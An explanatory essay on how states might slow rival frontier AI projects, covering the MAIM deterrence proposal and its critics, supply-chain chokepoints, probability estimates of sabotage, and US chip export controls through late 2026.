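# Control over frontier AI through the power to disrupt it

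## What it means to control AI by being able to stop it

A state that cannot build the most advanced artificial intelligence may still influence when and how other states build it. It can sabotage their projects, attack their data centres, or refuse to sell them the machines and materials they need. The Netherlands, for example, has no company among the top developers of AI models, but a Dutch firm, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Iran is not an AI power either, but its drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East on 1 March 2026. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) opens with this attack.

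Strategists use "frontier AI" to mean the most capable AI systems of the time and the projects that build them. Some think that those who can interrupt these projects could set the pace of the whole field. The best-known version of this idea is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). In this standoff, rivals hold back because each can disable any project that threatens it.

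### Denial capability and its neighbours

A state has denial capability when it can stop or delay another state's AI project, by attack or by withholding what the project needs. Glenn Snyder, a theorist of the early nuclear age, used the phrase in an almost opposite sense, to mean a defender's ability to hold off an invader. Mazarr (2021), in *Understanding Deterrence*, still equates a capability to deny with a capability to defend.

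That older sense survives in "deterrence by denial", which means discouraging an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. Swan's *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* gives the example of a driver who fits an anti-theft device and leaves nothing valuable in the car, so that thieves try an easier one. A government would be doing the same if it protected its data centres so well that rivals saw no point in striking them.

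In deterrence by punishment, the defender threatens to punish the attacker but does not make the attack impossible. During the Cold War, each superpower could absorb a nuclear strike and still annihilate the other. *Grand Strategy* (McCallion, 2025) treats this condition, known as mutual assured destruction, as the extreme form of deterrence by punishment.

Compellence means using threats to make a state stop or reverse something it is already doing. In October 1962, for example, the US Navy blockaded Cuba and President Kennedy demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles it had already placed there. Compellence is generally thought to be harder than deterrence because the target has to back down publicly.

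Whether a threat against an AI project is deterrence or compellence depends on whether the act it targets has already begun. Companies are already working towards more capable systems, so a demand to halt that work is compellence, while a warning against a step that nobody has yet taken is deterrence. The kind of threat a state is making therefore depends on where it draws its red lines, which are the acts it says or implies it will answer with force or sabotage.

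The target must also believe that compliance will keep it safe. McCallion takes this point from the strategist Thomas Schelling, who argued that "One more step and I'll shoot" works only with the implied promise not to shoot if the other side stops. Denial capability gives a state the means to carry out a threat, but it doesn't convince the target that the state will do so or that compliance will keep the target safe. A state can also use the capability without threatening anyone, by secretly slowing a rival's project.

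### What a frontier project needs

The chain of inputs starts years before anyone trains a model, with chipmaking equipment. The most important machines are ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits onto silicon and cost over $100 million each. Chip factories, or fabs, use this equipment along with wafers, chemicals and refined minerals to make processors. Taiwan makes 92% of the most advanced processors. Advanced packaging then joins the processor to high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory that only three companies supply, to form an AI chip.

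Data centres then bring the chips together. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, which provide the computing power that the industry calls compute. These data centres can draw gigawatts of electricity, and a new American power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection. The project also needs code and skilled staff, and Barnett notes that relatively few researchers can advance the frontier.

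The training run comes last. It takes weeks or months of computation, in which the model learns from data or practice, and produces a set of numbers called the model's weights. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index to measure how concentrated supply is at each point in this chain. The index squares each supplier's share of the market, adds the squares and multiplies the total by 10,000. A market with four equal suppliers scores 2,500, and one with a single supplier scores 10,000. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

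| Layer | Leading supplier | Share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | largest firm | 19% | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | three largest firms together | 63% | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory | largest of three firms | about 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, Taiwan | 90% | 8,100 |
| Gallium, a metal used in chips | China | 99% | 9,804 |
| EUV machines | ASML, Netherlands | 100% | about 10,000 |

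The figures date from July 2026, and the one for model use is rough because it comes from a single service that routes requests to different models. Even so, there are clearly many suppliers near the finished model and few near the raw inputs. The raw inputs are where the chokepoints are, meaning supplies or services controlled by so few that those few can cut others off.

Akimitsu also explains why the threat from a chokepoint is that an input will be cut off, not that its price will rise. When an input's price rises by one per cent, the cost of the product rises by one per cent multiplied by the input's share of that cost. If gallium made up a thousandth of the cost of a chip, doubling its price would add about a thousandth to that cost, which no buyer would notice. But without gallium, the factory could not make the chip at any price.

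Disruption near the end of the supply chain takes effect immediately. When a data centre loses power, any training run inside it stops. A halt in chip deliveries takes longer, because the developer can keep using the chips it has and is held back only when it tries to expand. Cutting off chipmaking equipment takes longest. According to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), China would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 if the US had not put pressure on the Dutch. In 2025 China was still a marginal producer of AI chips, though its developers had continued to produce competitive models. Staff and code don't fit well into this ordering. A laboratory can lose a few good researchers and carry on, and it still has its code after a thief copies it.

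A dangerous model is far easier to stop before it has been trained. Barnett points out that a model that took 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and that no outsider can confirm that its owner has deleted every copy. Preventing the training also gets harder each year, because better methods keep cutting the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates of the yearly reduction that range from threefold to sixtyfold, so it is very uncertain how long the opportunity to prevent training will last.

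### Why a state might intervene

Governments' motive for intervening, even at the risk of war, comes from the prospect of AI that goes well beyond a better chatbot. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that reaches human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets a higher bar, requiring AGI to match the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. The definitions are loose enough that a few researchers think AGI has already arrived. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks.

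Strategists are most alarmed by a fast route from one to the other. Hendrycks and colleagues call it intelligence recursion, meaning that AI systems carry out AI research and development with no human researchers in the loop. They imagine one AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace, copied 10,000 times. In theory, the copies would do the work of a million researchers. Even if they sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement, production and everyday use, which all move more slowly than software.

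A rival that developed more advanced AI first might gain new weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish an advantage that leaves nuclear deterrence intact from one that overturns it, for instance by locating hidden submarines or stopping every incoming missile. The second kind would be a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects statements of this view, including former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's suggestion that a lead of only months could be decisive.

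There are good reasons to doubt that AI would give a state a decisive advantage. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to beat. CNAS adds that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and force, which might be unworkable. But a government can act out of fear of a rival's decisive advantage, without proof that one is coming. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that such fear could tempt America's adversaries into preventive conflict. A preventive attack is meant to stop a future shift in power, whereas a pre-emptive attack answers an assault thought to be imminent. In the early 1960s, American officials considered a preventive attack to cripple China's nuclear programme.

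The other motive is fear of losing control, meaning that a very capable AI escapes the direction of the people who built it. The builder's rivals face a far stronger opponent if it keeps control and share the disaster if it doesn't. Hendrycks and colleagues base much of their argument on this double bind. The risk of losing control also gives a state a reason to want its own projects slowed, which ordinary arms races seldom do.

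### Who holds which means in late 2026

The United States leads in frontier AI and China follows. Chinese organisations released more frontier models in Akimitsu's sample for 2025, with 79 of the 164 against 68 from American organisations, but a count of releases does not show whose models were strongest. President Trump insists that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", while CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley. The two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. CNAS welcomes such channels and also advises Washington to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

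More countries hold the means to disrupt frontier AI than have laboratories developing it. American companies design most AI chips and run the largest cloud services. The Netherlands and Japan make advanced chipmaking tools, Taiwan makes the processors, and South Korea has two of the three memory suppliers. China refines most of the world's gallium, rare earths and graphite, and in 2024 it banned gallium exports to the United States. Gulf states that host American data centres may gain leverage over the companies that use them. The United States has brought many of its partners into a supply-chain grouping, Pax Silica, which had 24 signatories by the time Brookings published *Middle power AI agency*.

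No one on this list is self-sufficient. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) gives the example of South Korea's memory producers, which depend on imported machinery and chemicals. A state that cuts off others is usually vulnerable to being cut off itself.

### Attacking and withholding

Attacks target what a rival already has. They range from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to physical strikes, and strategists often place them on an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly grave hostile steps from spying to war. An attacker must be able to reach its target but doesn't need a place in the supply chain, as Iran's drones showed. It also risks retaliation.

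Withholding a product limits what a rival can build next. Only a state with something scarce can do it, which is why Chatham House advises middle powers to make themselves indispensable in one segment of the supply chain. A scarce product can also protect its maker. Lawfare describes the long-held belief that Taiwan's chip industry acts as a "silicon shield" against Chinese attack. Refusing to sell is less likely than a missile strike to start a war, but it becomes less effective with use. Manufacturers that are cut off suffer at first because they cannot approve new suppliers quickly, but then they stockpile, find substitutes and build their own supply chains. In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan, a former policy lead at the UK AI Security Institute, asks whether holding a chokepoint brings leverage at all.

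People who accept this still disagree about what a government should do. Some want rivals to threaten one another's projects openly. Others prefer to withhold chips and materials, or think making their own country resilient is safer than sabotaging anyone. Still others would keep force in reserve to uphold an agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) holds that a coalition including the United States and China could bring in other developers or suppress their work.

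The disagreement is partly about facts that outsiders can barely observe, such as how long an attack would delay a developer with spare capacity elsewhere, or whether an intelligence service could tell a dangerous training run from an ordinary one before it finished. The rest is about how governments behave under threat. A state convinced that superintelligence will determine its future might stop when a rival demands it, but it might also hide the project or retaliate. The closest evidence comes from past attacks on nuclear programmes and embargoes on strategic goods.

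## The case for threatening to disable rival AI projects

The most direct way to use denial capability is to threaten rivals with it openly. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, argued for this in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who co-founded the data company Scale AI. Under their proposal, MAIM, the leading states would leave their AI projects open to attack by one another.

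### From a rival's superintelligence to sabotage

The argument begins with what a government should expect if a rival alone gets superintelligence. For the case where the rival keeps the system under control, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), worry less about any single weapon than about how fast the rival could invent and field new ones. They expect this gap to end in complete domination, even though weaker states have often lived with stronger neighbours. Promises would do little to reassure other states. In their example, Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance that the system was for peaceful use.

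Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a government doesn't need to judge in advance whether a rival's engineers are competent, because a rival that loses control of its AI also endangers its neighbours.

On this view, governments also have the means to disable rival projects. Hendrycks and Khoja point to the size of the data centres, lax security at most laboratories, and supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. Protecting against all of these would take time and money that a developer needs to stay ahead.

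A leader who accepts these points has reason to race for a monopoly only if its value, multiplied by the chance that the project survives to completion, is greater than the value of staying roughly level with rivals. The prospect of sabotage lowers that chance, and if it falls far enough, the state does better by holding back, even if it badly wants the monopoly. Its rivals make the same calculation about their own projects, which produces a standoff without a treaty or goodwill. The calculation changes if holding back would be as bad for a state as being attacked, which is one of the main objections to MAIM.

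### The rungs of the ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues' escalation ladder starts with espionage, then moves to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on AI facilities, and finally wider hostilities, in which a state threatens things unrelated to AI. They think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary, and they want states to improve their cyber capabilities partly to avoid resorting to them.

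The ladder also lets a state communicate. A state that objects to a rival's project can start with a mild step and escalate if the rival carries on, showing each time how seriously it takes the matter. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that where talks have failed to establish what is unacceptable, a state can use an early act of sabotage to tell the rival that it has crossed a line.

### Prevention in place of retaliation

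The name MAIM deliberately echoes MAD (mutual assured destruction). Under MAD, a state retaliates after an attack, so it needs to know who attacked it. Under MAIM, a state acts before it is attacked, as soon as it sees a rival's project as a threat to its survival. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They call such action pre-emption, though an attack on an unfinished AI project would usually count as preventive in the stricter sense of the terms.

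They conclude from the difference that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, so a state needs no protected reserve of weapons to make it work. Nor does it depend on attribution, because a ruined training run sets the developer back just as much if the saboteur stays anonymous, and a developer who expects such setbacks has less reason to race. They also expect less of MAIM than the world has expected of MAD. It only has to hold off a destabilising superintelligence for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

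Michael Mazarr, a deterrence scholar at the research organisation RAND, thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that peace depended on neither side being able to get away with a first strike, whereas MAIM makes striking first the normal way of keeping order.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are holding MAIM to the standards of a different theory, and that MAD itself has lasted even though reality has strained its assumptions. They are right that sabotage can slow a project without the systems that retaliation requires. But Mazarr worries about whether either side could safely wait. A Cold War president who doubted a warning of incoming missiles could wait, because enough American weapons would survive to answer a real attack. A leader who doubts a report about a rival's AI has no such assurance, because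 if the report is true, the chance to act may be gone within months.

The claim about attribution is also hard to reconcile with the idea of sabotage as a message. Anonymous sabotage can slow a rival, but the rival can't learn from it what to stop doing or whose demand to meet, and may even mistake it for an ordinary technical failure. An open attack conveys the message clearly, but it also lets the victim know whom to retaliate against.

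### What would keep the standoff steady

Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect such a standoff to stay stable without deliberate effort. They cite as a precedent the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that neither could hope to attack and then block the other's retaliation. They propose several measures with a similar purpose.

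One way to reduce the risk of escalation is for rival governments to make clear in advance what increasingly severe steps they would take against a dangerous AI project. Each is then less likely to mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should tie their threats to concrete national security interests and keep discussing where their red lines are.

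Another measure is to build large data centres in remote places, much as the superpowers put many of their missile silos far from big cities. An attack on an isolated site would kill fewer people, and the victim would be less likely to see it as an attack on its population or armed forces.

States should also avoid fortifying their projects, even though governments normally protect what they value. Heavy defences suggest that a state intends to finish its project whatever others think, and they give rivals a reason to attack before the defences are complete. The same reasoning extends to computer security. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy says that people who favour MAIM should want projects to stop short of the very highest level of security, so that foreign governments can see into them and disrupt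 them without missiles.

That advice is hard to reconcile with another of Hendrycks and colleagues' aims, keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. A laboratory's security would have to be weak enough for a foreign intelligence service to get in but strong enough to keep out everyone less capable. This may be possible, since governments have better hackers than most criminals do, but that difference in ability is unlikely to stay the same for long.

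The remaining measures are meant to give governments better information about rival projects. A government that relies on spies may learn things late or get them wrong, and might attack a data centre that only runs a consumer chatbot. Transparency would help it tell threatening projects from harmless ones, and inspections would let it check what its rival had declared. The proposals include verifying the location of AI chips and AI-assisted inspections of data centres, which could in principle confirm that a developer was keeping to agreed limits without exposing its secrets. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that states would accept any of this unprompted, but expect the threat of sabotage to persuade them.

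### A description and a recommendation

MAIM makes a descriptive claim and a normative one, and Delaney found that critics had often confused the two. The descriptive claim is that states will stop one another from building superintelligence unilaterally. The normative claim is that this is the safest path available, so governments should help to maintain it. A person could consistently expect sabotage and dread it, or want the standoff but doubt that any government would dare to enforce it.

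In their original paper, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" facing the AI superpowers. In a TIME article for general readers, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they more cautiously expected it to "become the default regime" as nations recognized the possibility. The cautious version is easier to defend, because a threat can restrain only a government that believes in it. Mazarr sees little sign of that belief in Washington or Beijing, where investment in AI has grown rapidly. American officials and company leaders assume that they are ahead and will stay there. Iran's attack on Amazon's data centres was part of a wider conflict with the United States, so we can infer little from it about whether anyone would use force to prevent superintelligence. States certainly have some ability to disrupt rival AI projects, and they spy on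 one another constantly, but the shared expectation needed for deterrence is still missing, or at least isn't yet visible.

Delaney compares three futures to show what the normative claim depends on. In one, sabotage escalates into a nuclear war between the United States and China. In another, the two countries negotiate a long joint slowdown. In the last, China does nothing and the United States races to superintelligence alone. Choosing between them means judging how bad a nuclear war would be, whether the time gained would help researchers solve alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), and how a future shared with China compares with one dominated by the United States. People who think alignment is nearly hopeless without a long pause may accept some risk of military strikes to get one. Those whose greatest fear is a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks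 the sun and ruins harvests, will want governments to avoid any policy that makes strikes more likely.

### One chance in four

Delaney also tried to estimate how likely the descriptive claim is to be true. For simplicity, he assumed that the United States leads and China does the sabotaging, though he noted that Russia might have a stronger motive because it can't compete in AI by other means. He broke the argument into three premises and gave each a probability.

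He put a 70% chance on China coming to expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence. By this he meant that the Communist Party would lose power or that China would cease to be a great power. The premise depends on AI advancing at a moderate pace. If progress is too sudden, China may not notice in time, and if it is too slow, China may stay close enough behind to have little to fear. The premise is also open to doubt because many influential people in China don't think today's language models will lead to superintelligence, and because China's nuclear weapons might protect it even from a country with superintelligence.

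If China did have that fear, Delaney gave a 60% chance that it would attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months. He thinks the strategic logic is strong but that Chinese leaders might struggle to act on it. Great powers routinely launch cyberattacks on each other, but physical attacks on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside current norms. China might also fear retaliation, or might expect to copy American advances quickly.

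Finally, he gave a 60% chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three figures gives about 25% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252).

Delaney defines each of his later figures as conditional on the premises before it. The chance that A, B and C are all true equals the chance of A, times the chance of B given A, times the chance of C given both A and B. Multiplying his figures is therefore correct whether or not the premises are related, and he didn't need to add that he was treating them as largely independent.

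Independence would matter if the 60% figures were overall chances, and it is easy to estimate them that way by mistake. The premises are probably correlated. Clear evidence that AI was transforming military power would alarm China, make it bolder, and perhaps also make American leaders more willing to negotiate. Suppose, for illustration, that there is an even chance of an alarmed world, where the three probabilities are 90%, 80% and 80%, and a calm one, where they are 50%, 40% and 40%. The averages are still 70%, 60% and 60%, but if the premises are independent within each world, all three now hold about 33% of the time. Depending on how much the premises overlap, the same averages could give any answer from zero to 60%. Correlation could also work against MAIM because, as Delaney points out, China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce American response.

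Readers who commented on the essay gave quite different estimates. One put China's fear of disempowerment at 90%, low-level sabotage at 95% and American acquiescence at 70%. These multiply to about 60%, though the reader expected the three to be correlated. The same reader gave direct strikes only a 20% chance. Another thought 70% was far too high for that fear, because elderly party leaders would find the idea outlandish and Chinese technology firms would keep assuring them that China was close behind.

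Delaney's figure also doesn't match the claim it is supposed to measure. His second premise requires actual attacks, so it would fail if the United States slowed down because it expected sabotage, even though MAIM would have achieved the best outcome for a deterrent, which is to work without being used. A six-month delay would satisfy the premise but fall far short of preventing an American superintelligence. The 25% is therefore a rough guess about one course of events, in which China attacks and the United States gives way.

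### The American version

Under MAIM, every leading state would have to accept the same vulnerability. CNAS proposed to Washington a more one-sided exercise on intervening against Chinese AGI. The proposal appeared in a report published on 27 August 2026 and written by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration. None of his recommendations would have the United States leave its own projects open to Chinese interference. He advised the government to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China developed it first, and to improve its tracking of the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems.

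Stokes divided the future into four phases: both countries are still pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, one has it, or both do. He warned that the phases could blur if AGI turned out to have no clear or observable starting point. Participants in an exercise on when to intervene would face that difficulty, which is a fair reason to hold one.

The body of Stokes's report covers harsher options than its summary. In *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Wilkins (2026) quotes a passage on how a "laggard state" might sabotage the leader's systems by infiltration or cyberattack, and another suggesting that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Stokes also considered military strikes on data centres. In *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama*, the French technology site Developpez.com quotes him in translation as calling this the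 most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

Stokes went a little further at an online event on 3 September. The Chinese portal China.com reported his remarks in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), whose headline calls the idea "utterly reckless". According to the article, he said that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other bodies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action. This was a call to prepare for a decision about strikes, but the headline of Collins (2026), *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, turned it into an instruction to carry them out, which neither the recommendation nor the reported remarks contain. Still, exercises tend to produce plans, and critics had reason to object to the milder version too. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog,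 said that it would be extremely reckless to attack data centres because of how China might use them in future, and that an attack could start a war between two nuclear powers.

### How China has responded

The China.com article, which came from the nationalist news site Guancha, acknowledged that a think tank does not speak for the American government, but accused CNAS of poisoning the atmosphere by discussing strikes in public and of using a hypothetical technology to justify attacking civilian infrastructure. It added that competition in technology is no reason for war. Peng Jiahao, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, also responded in Kankan News's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), whose headline attributes the talk of attacks to American anxiety.

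Chinese officials have spoken in broader terms. In August 2026, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian was asked about a reported American plan to stop partner countries from also joining rival AI initiatives. He opposed bloc confrontation over AI and urged all parties to give up zero-sum thinking (Dong and Sun, 2026, *外交部：坚决反对在人工智能问题上搞选边站队*). In September, another spokesman, Guo Jiakun, was asked about American AI companies that describe China's progress as a threat. He replied that spreading such stories serves nobody's interests (China.com, 2026, *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益*). Neither spokesman was discussing sabotage, but their position is hard to reconcile with a public system of mutual threats.

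Chinese scholars who work on the subject have mostly argued for cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy wants practical safety work to proceed alongside competition. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao 2026) starts from the official dialogue that the two presidents agreed to in May 2026, after a two-year gap. Xue Lan, an adviser to the Chinese government, told an audience at the US Capitol that "If one country is not safe, all of us are not safe." *MAD problem*, which quotes him, describes Chinese experts as seeing AI as more like nuclear power than a nuclear weapon. Mazarr likewise gathers from most accounts that Chinese experts expect a gradual contest, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

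This is a problem for MAIM, because a country that expects a gradual contest has little reason to attack a rival's training run. The fear of losing control is better received. Xue's remark is close to the half of Hendrycks and colleagues' argument that concerns an AI nobody controls, and he takes it as a reason to cooperate. Public statements are weak evidence of what the Chinese military is planning, and opinion could change quickly if American systems began to show decisive military uses. The reaction to CNAS also suggests a practical obstacle. MAIM needs rival governments to discuss calmly which acts would lead to which attacks, but one think tank's proposal for an exercise drew accusations of warmongering.

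### Whether the race or the threat is to blame

Several critics have warned that MAIM could cause the conflict it is meant to prevent. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND feared that a state with poor intelligence would attack too soon. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argued that states' progress would be much harder for rivals to observe than MAIM requires. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that these dangers are real, but reply that they come from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM, because governments would still fear a rival's monopoly, have bad information, and be able to attack. In their view, MAIM adds a set of rules that makes the situation less volatile.

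Rehman and colleagues had called threats of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that those words describe the state that seeks total dominance, and that threatening to stop it is self-defence. They admit that few people yet see building superintelligence as a hostile act, but they expect norms to change, since nuclear deterrence would also have sounded absurd in 1930.

The reply refutes the view that the temptation to sabotage began with MAIM. A government that believed a rival was months from permanent supremacy would consider an attack regardless of what strategists had written. The reply also shows that critics need to propose an alternative, since abandoning the doctrine wouldn't remove the fear of a rival's supremacy.

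The argument is less convincing as a defence of the proposal itself. Hendrycks and Khoja want norms to become "more accepting of efforts to disrupt" a rival's AI. That change would make it easier to justify attacks that are now nearly unthinkable, including attacks based on a mistake, so the policy itself would raise the risk of such attacks. The fair comparison is between a race in which states openly threaten one another's projects and one in which they do something else, such as promising to leave those projects alone, as Mazarr prefers. Pointing out that both races are dangerous doesn't settle which is worse.

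The argument about fortification has a similar weakness. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM is useful even against a state determined to race, because that state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project and would have less left for research. If it did so while refusing to negotiate or open itself to scrutiny, they say, rivals could take this as confirming its belligerence and consider stronger measures. But the threats MAIM relies on would themselves encourage states to fortify, and a state might protect its data centres and keep foreigners out of them because it feared attack. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which steps that one side takes for its own safety look to the other like preparations for aggression.

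The strongest remaining argument for MAIM is that threats would lead to inspection. Its proponents say wary governments won't accept limits on AI unless someone can detect and stop cheating, and won't develop ways to detect it without a pressing reason. If the threat of sabotage gave them that reason, MAIM might justify some added risk in the meantime. But states could instead respond by hiding their projects, and an inspector who can confirm that a data centre is harmless can also tell an attacker which ones are worth hitting.

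## The case for withholding chips and materials

A state that wants to slow a rival's AI without attacking it can refuse to sell the rival what it needs. *Weaponized Interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), is the best-known account of when this works. Farrell and Newman argue that global networks tend to become lopsided, whereas many scholars had expected globalisation to spread power thinly by giving every country a choice of trading partners. A newcomer gains most by connecting where others are already connected, so the busiest points attract most of the new links. Banks, for example, send payment instructions through SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative, because almost every other bank uses it. Farrell and Newman add that companies often centralise to keep things simple.

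A state with power over such a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. After the attacks of September 2001, for example, the US Treasury searched SWIFT's records for terrorist finance. The state can also shut an adversary out, which they call the chokepoint effect. In 2012, for instance, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under Western pressure. Farrell and Newman stress that the state needs legal authority over the hub and suitable institutions at home to do either. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes the goal as a bargaining advantage. That is a wider aim than denial, because a government that wants concessions must be willing to restore access once it gets them.

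AI chips only partly fit the theory. The industry is concentrated mainly because its products are hard to make, though network effects also contribute, as programmers write for Nvidia's chips because other programmers do. The United States applies its export law even to chips made in Taiwan with American technology, but it needs the Dutch and Japanese governments to agree to restrict the machines that print the chips.

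The larger difference is that a bank needs SWIFT for every payment, while the owner of a chip can run it for years after delivery, or resell it, without the maker knowing. The seller can therefore cut off only future supplies, and can't easily trace past ones. By contrast, a company that rents out computing power over the internet knows who its customers are and can end the service at any time. American policy has been moving towards this kind of control since 2022.

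### Why refuse to sell rather than attack

Withholding works slowly, but its effect compounds in a fast-growing industry. If two countries start with equal amounts of compute, and one doubles its stock every year while the other can add nothing, the second has half as much as the first after one year and an eighth as much after three. Unlike a saboteur, the country doing the withholding also doesn't need to know which of its rival's data centres is running a dangerous training run, or when.

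Governments also restrict exports routinely. A 2018 law lets the US Commerce Department do so on security grounds without advance notice. Refusing to sell kills nobody and leaves the target no destroyed building to avenge. An official can grant a refused licence the next month, whereas a destroyed data centre might take years to replace. This reversibility helps with the assurance problem with threats of force, because the seller can offer to resume sales in return for compliance.

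These advantages have limits. A government can reverse a refusal to sell chips, but it cannot recall chips that are already running in another country. The low risk of war also depends on what the target thinks is at stake. A government that expected superintelligence to decide its future might see a complete cut-off as little better than an attack, and some embargoes before the AI era ended in war. China has so far responded with verbal objections and trade measures. When Congress moved to add three export-control bills to its annual defence bill in July 2026, Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

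### American controls since 2022

In October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences to sell China advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The rules defined a controlled chip by its performance, so Nvidia designed slower versions that fell just below the limits. A year later, BIS extended the rules to cover those chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) describes the new rules as an effort to restrict China's ability both to buy high-end chips and to make them.

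The Biden administration went furthest in January 2025, in its last days, when it issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule extended licensing well beyond China and, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), added a control on the weights of some advanced models. BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China still need a licence for advanced chips wherever they operate, as they have since November 2023. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* notes that BIS had to remind exporters of this on 31 May 2026.

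The Trump administration changed its policy on chip sales to China itself several times. In April 2025, it stopped Nvidia from selling the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and in July it allowed sales again. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could also sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds, a payment he called a tariff.

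The official text followed on 15 January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal for such licences with case-by-case review. The policy covers chips that score below 21,000 on total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Since 2023, the strictest licence requirement had started at a score of 4,800.

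The exporter must show that the sale won't make American customers wait longer for their chips. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount American customers have received. This cap is fairly loose, since China could have 500,000 H200s if American customers had received a million, and it takes no account of how much compute China already has. BIS also kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' facilities in other countries, so a Chinese company had a better chance of getting a licence for a data centre in China than for one in Malaysia.

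Renting remained the main way around the controls until 16 November 2026, when BIS announced a 132-page rule on foreign data centres. Data centres that serve companies from China, Russia and other embargoed countries must identify their end users (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). The stated aim is to stop companies based in those countries from using American chips to train advanced models (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The rule also requires licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary sees a high risk of diversion. It took effect on 19 November (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026), and companies with existing business have 90 days to get licences.

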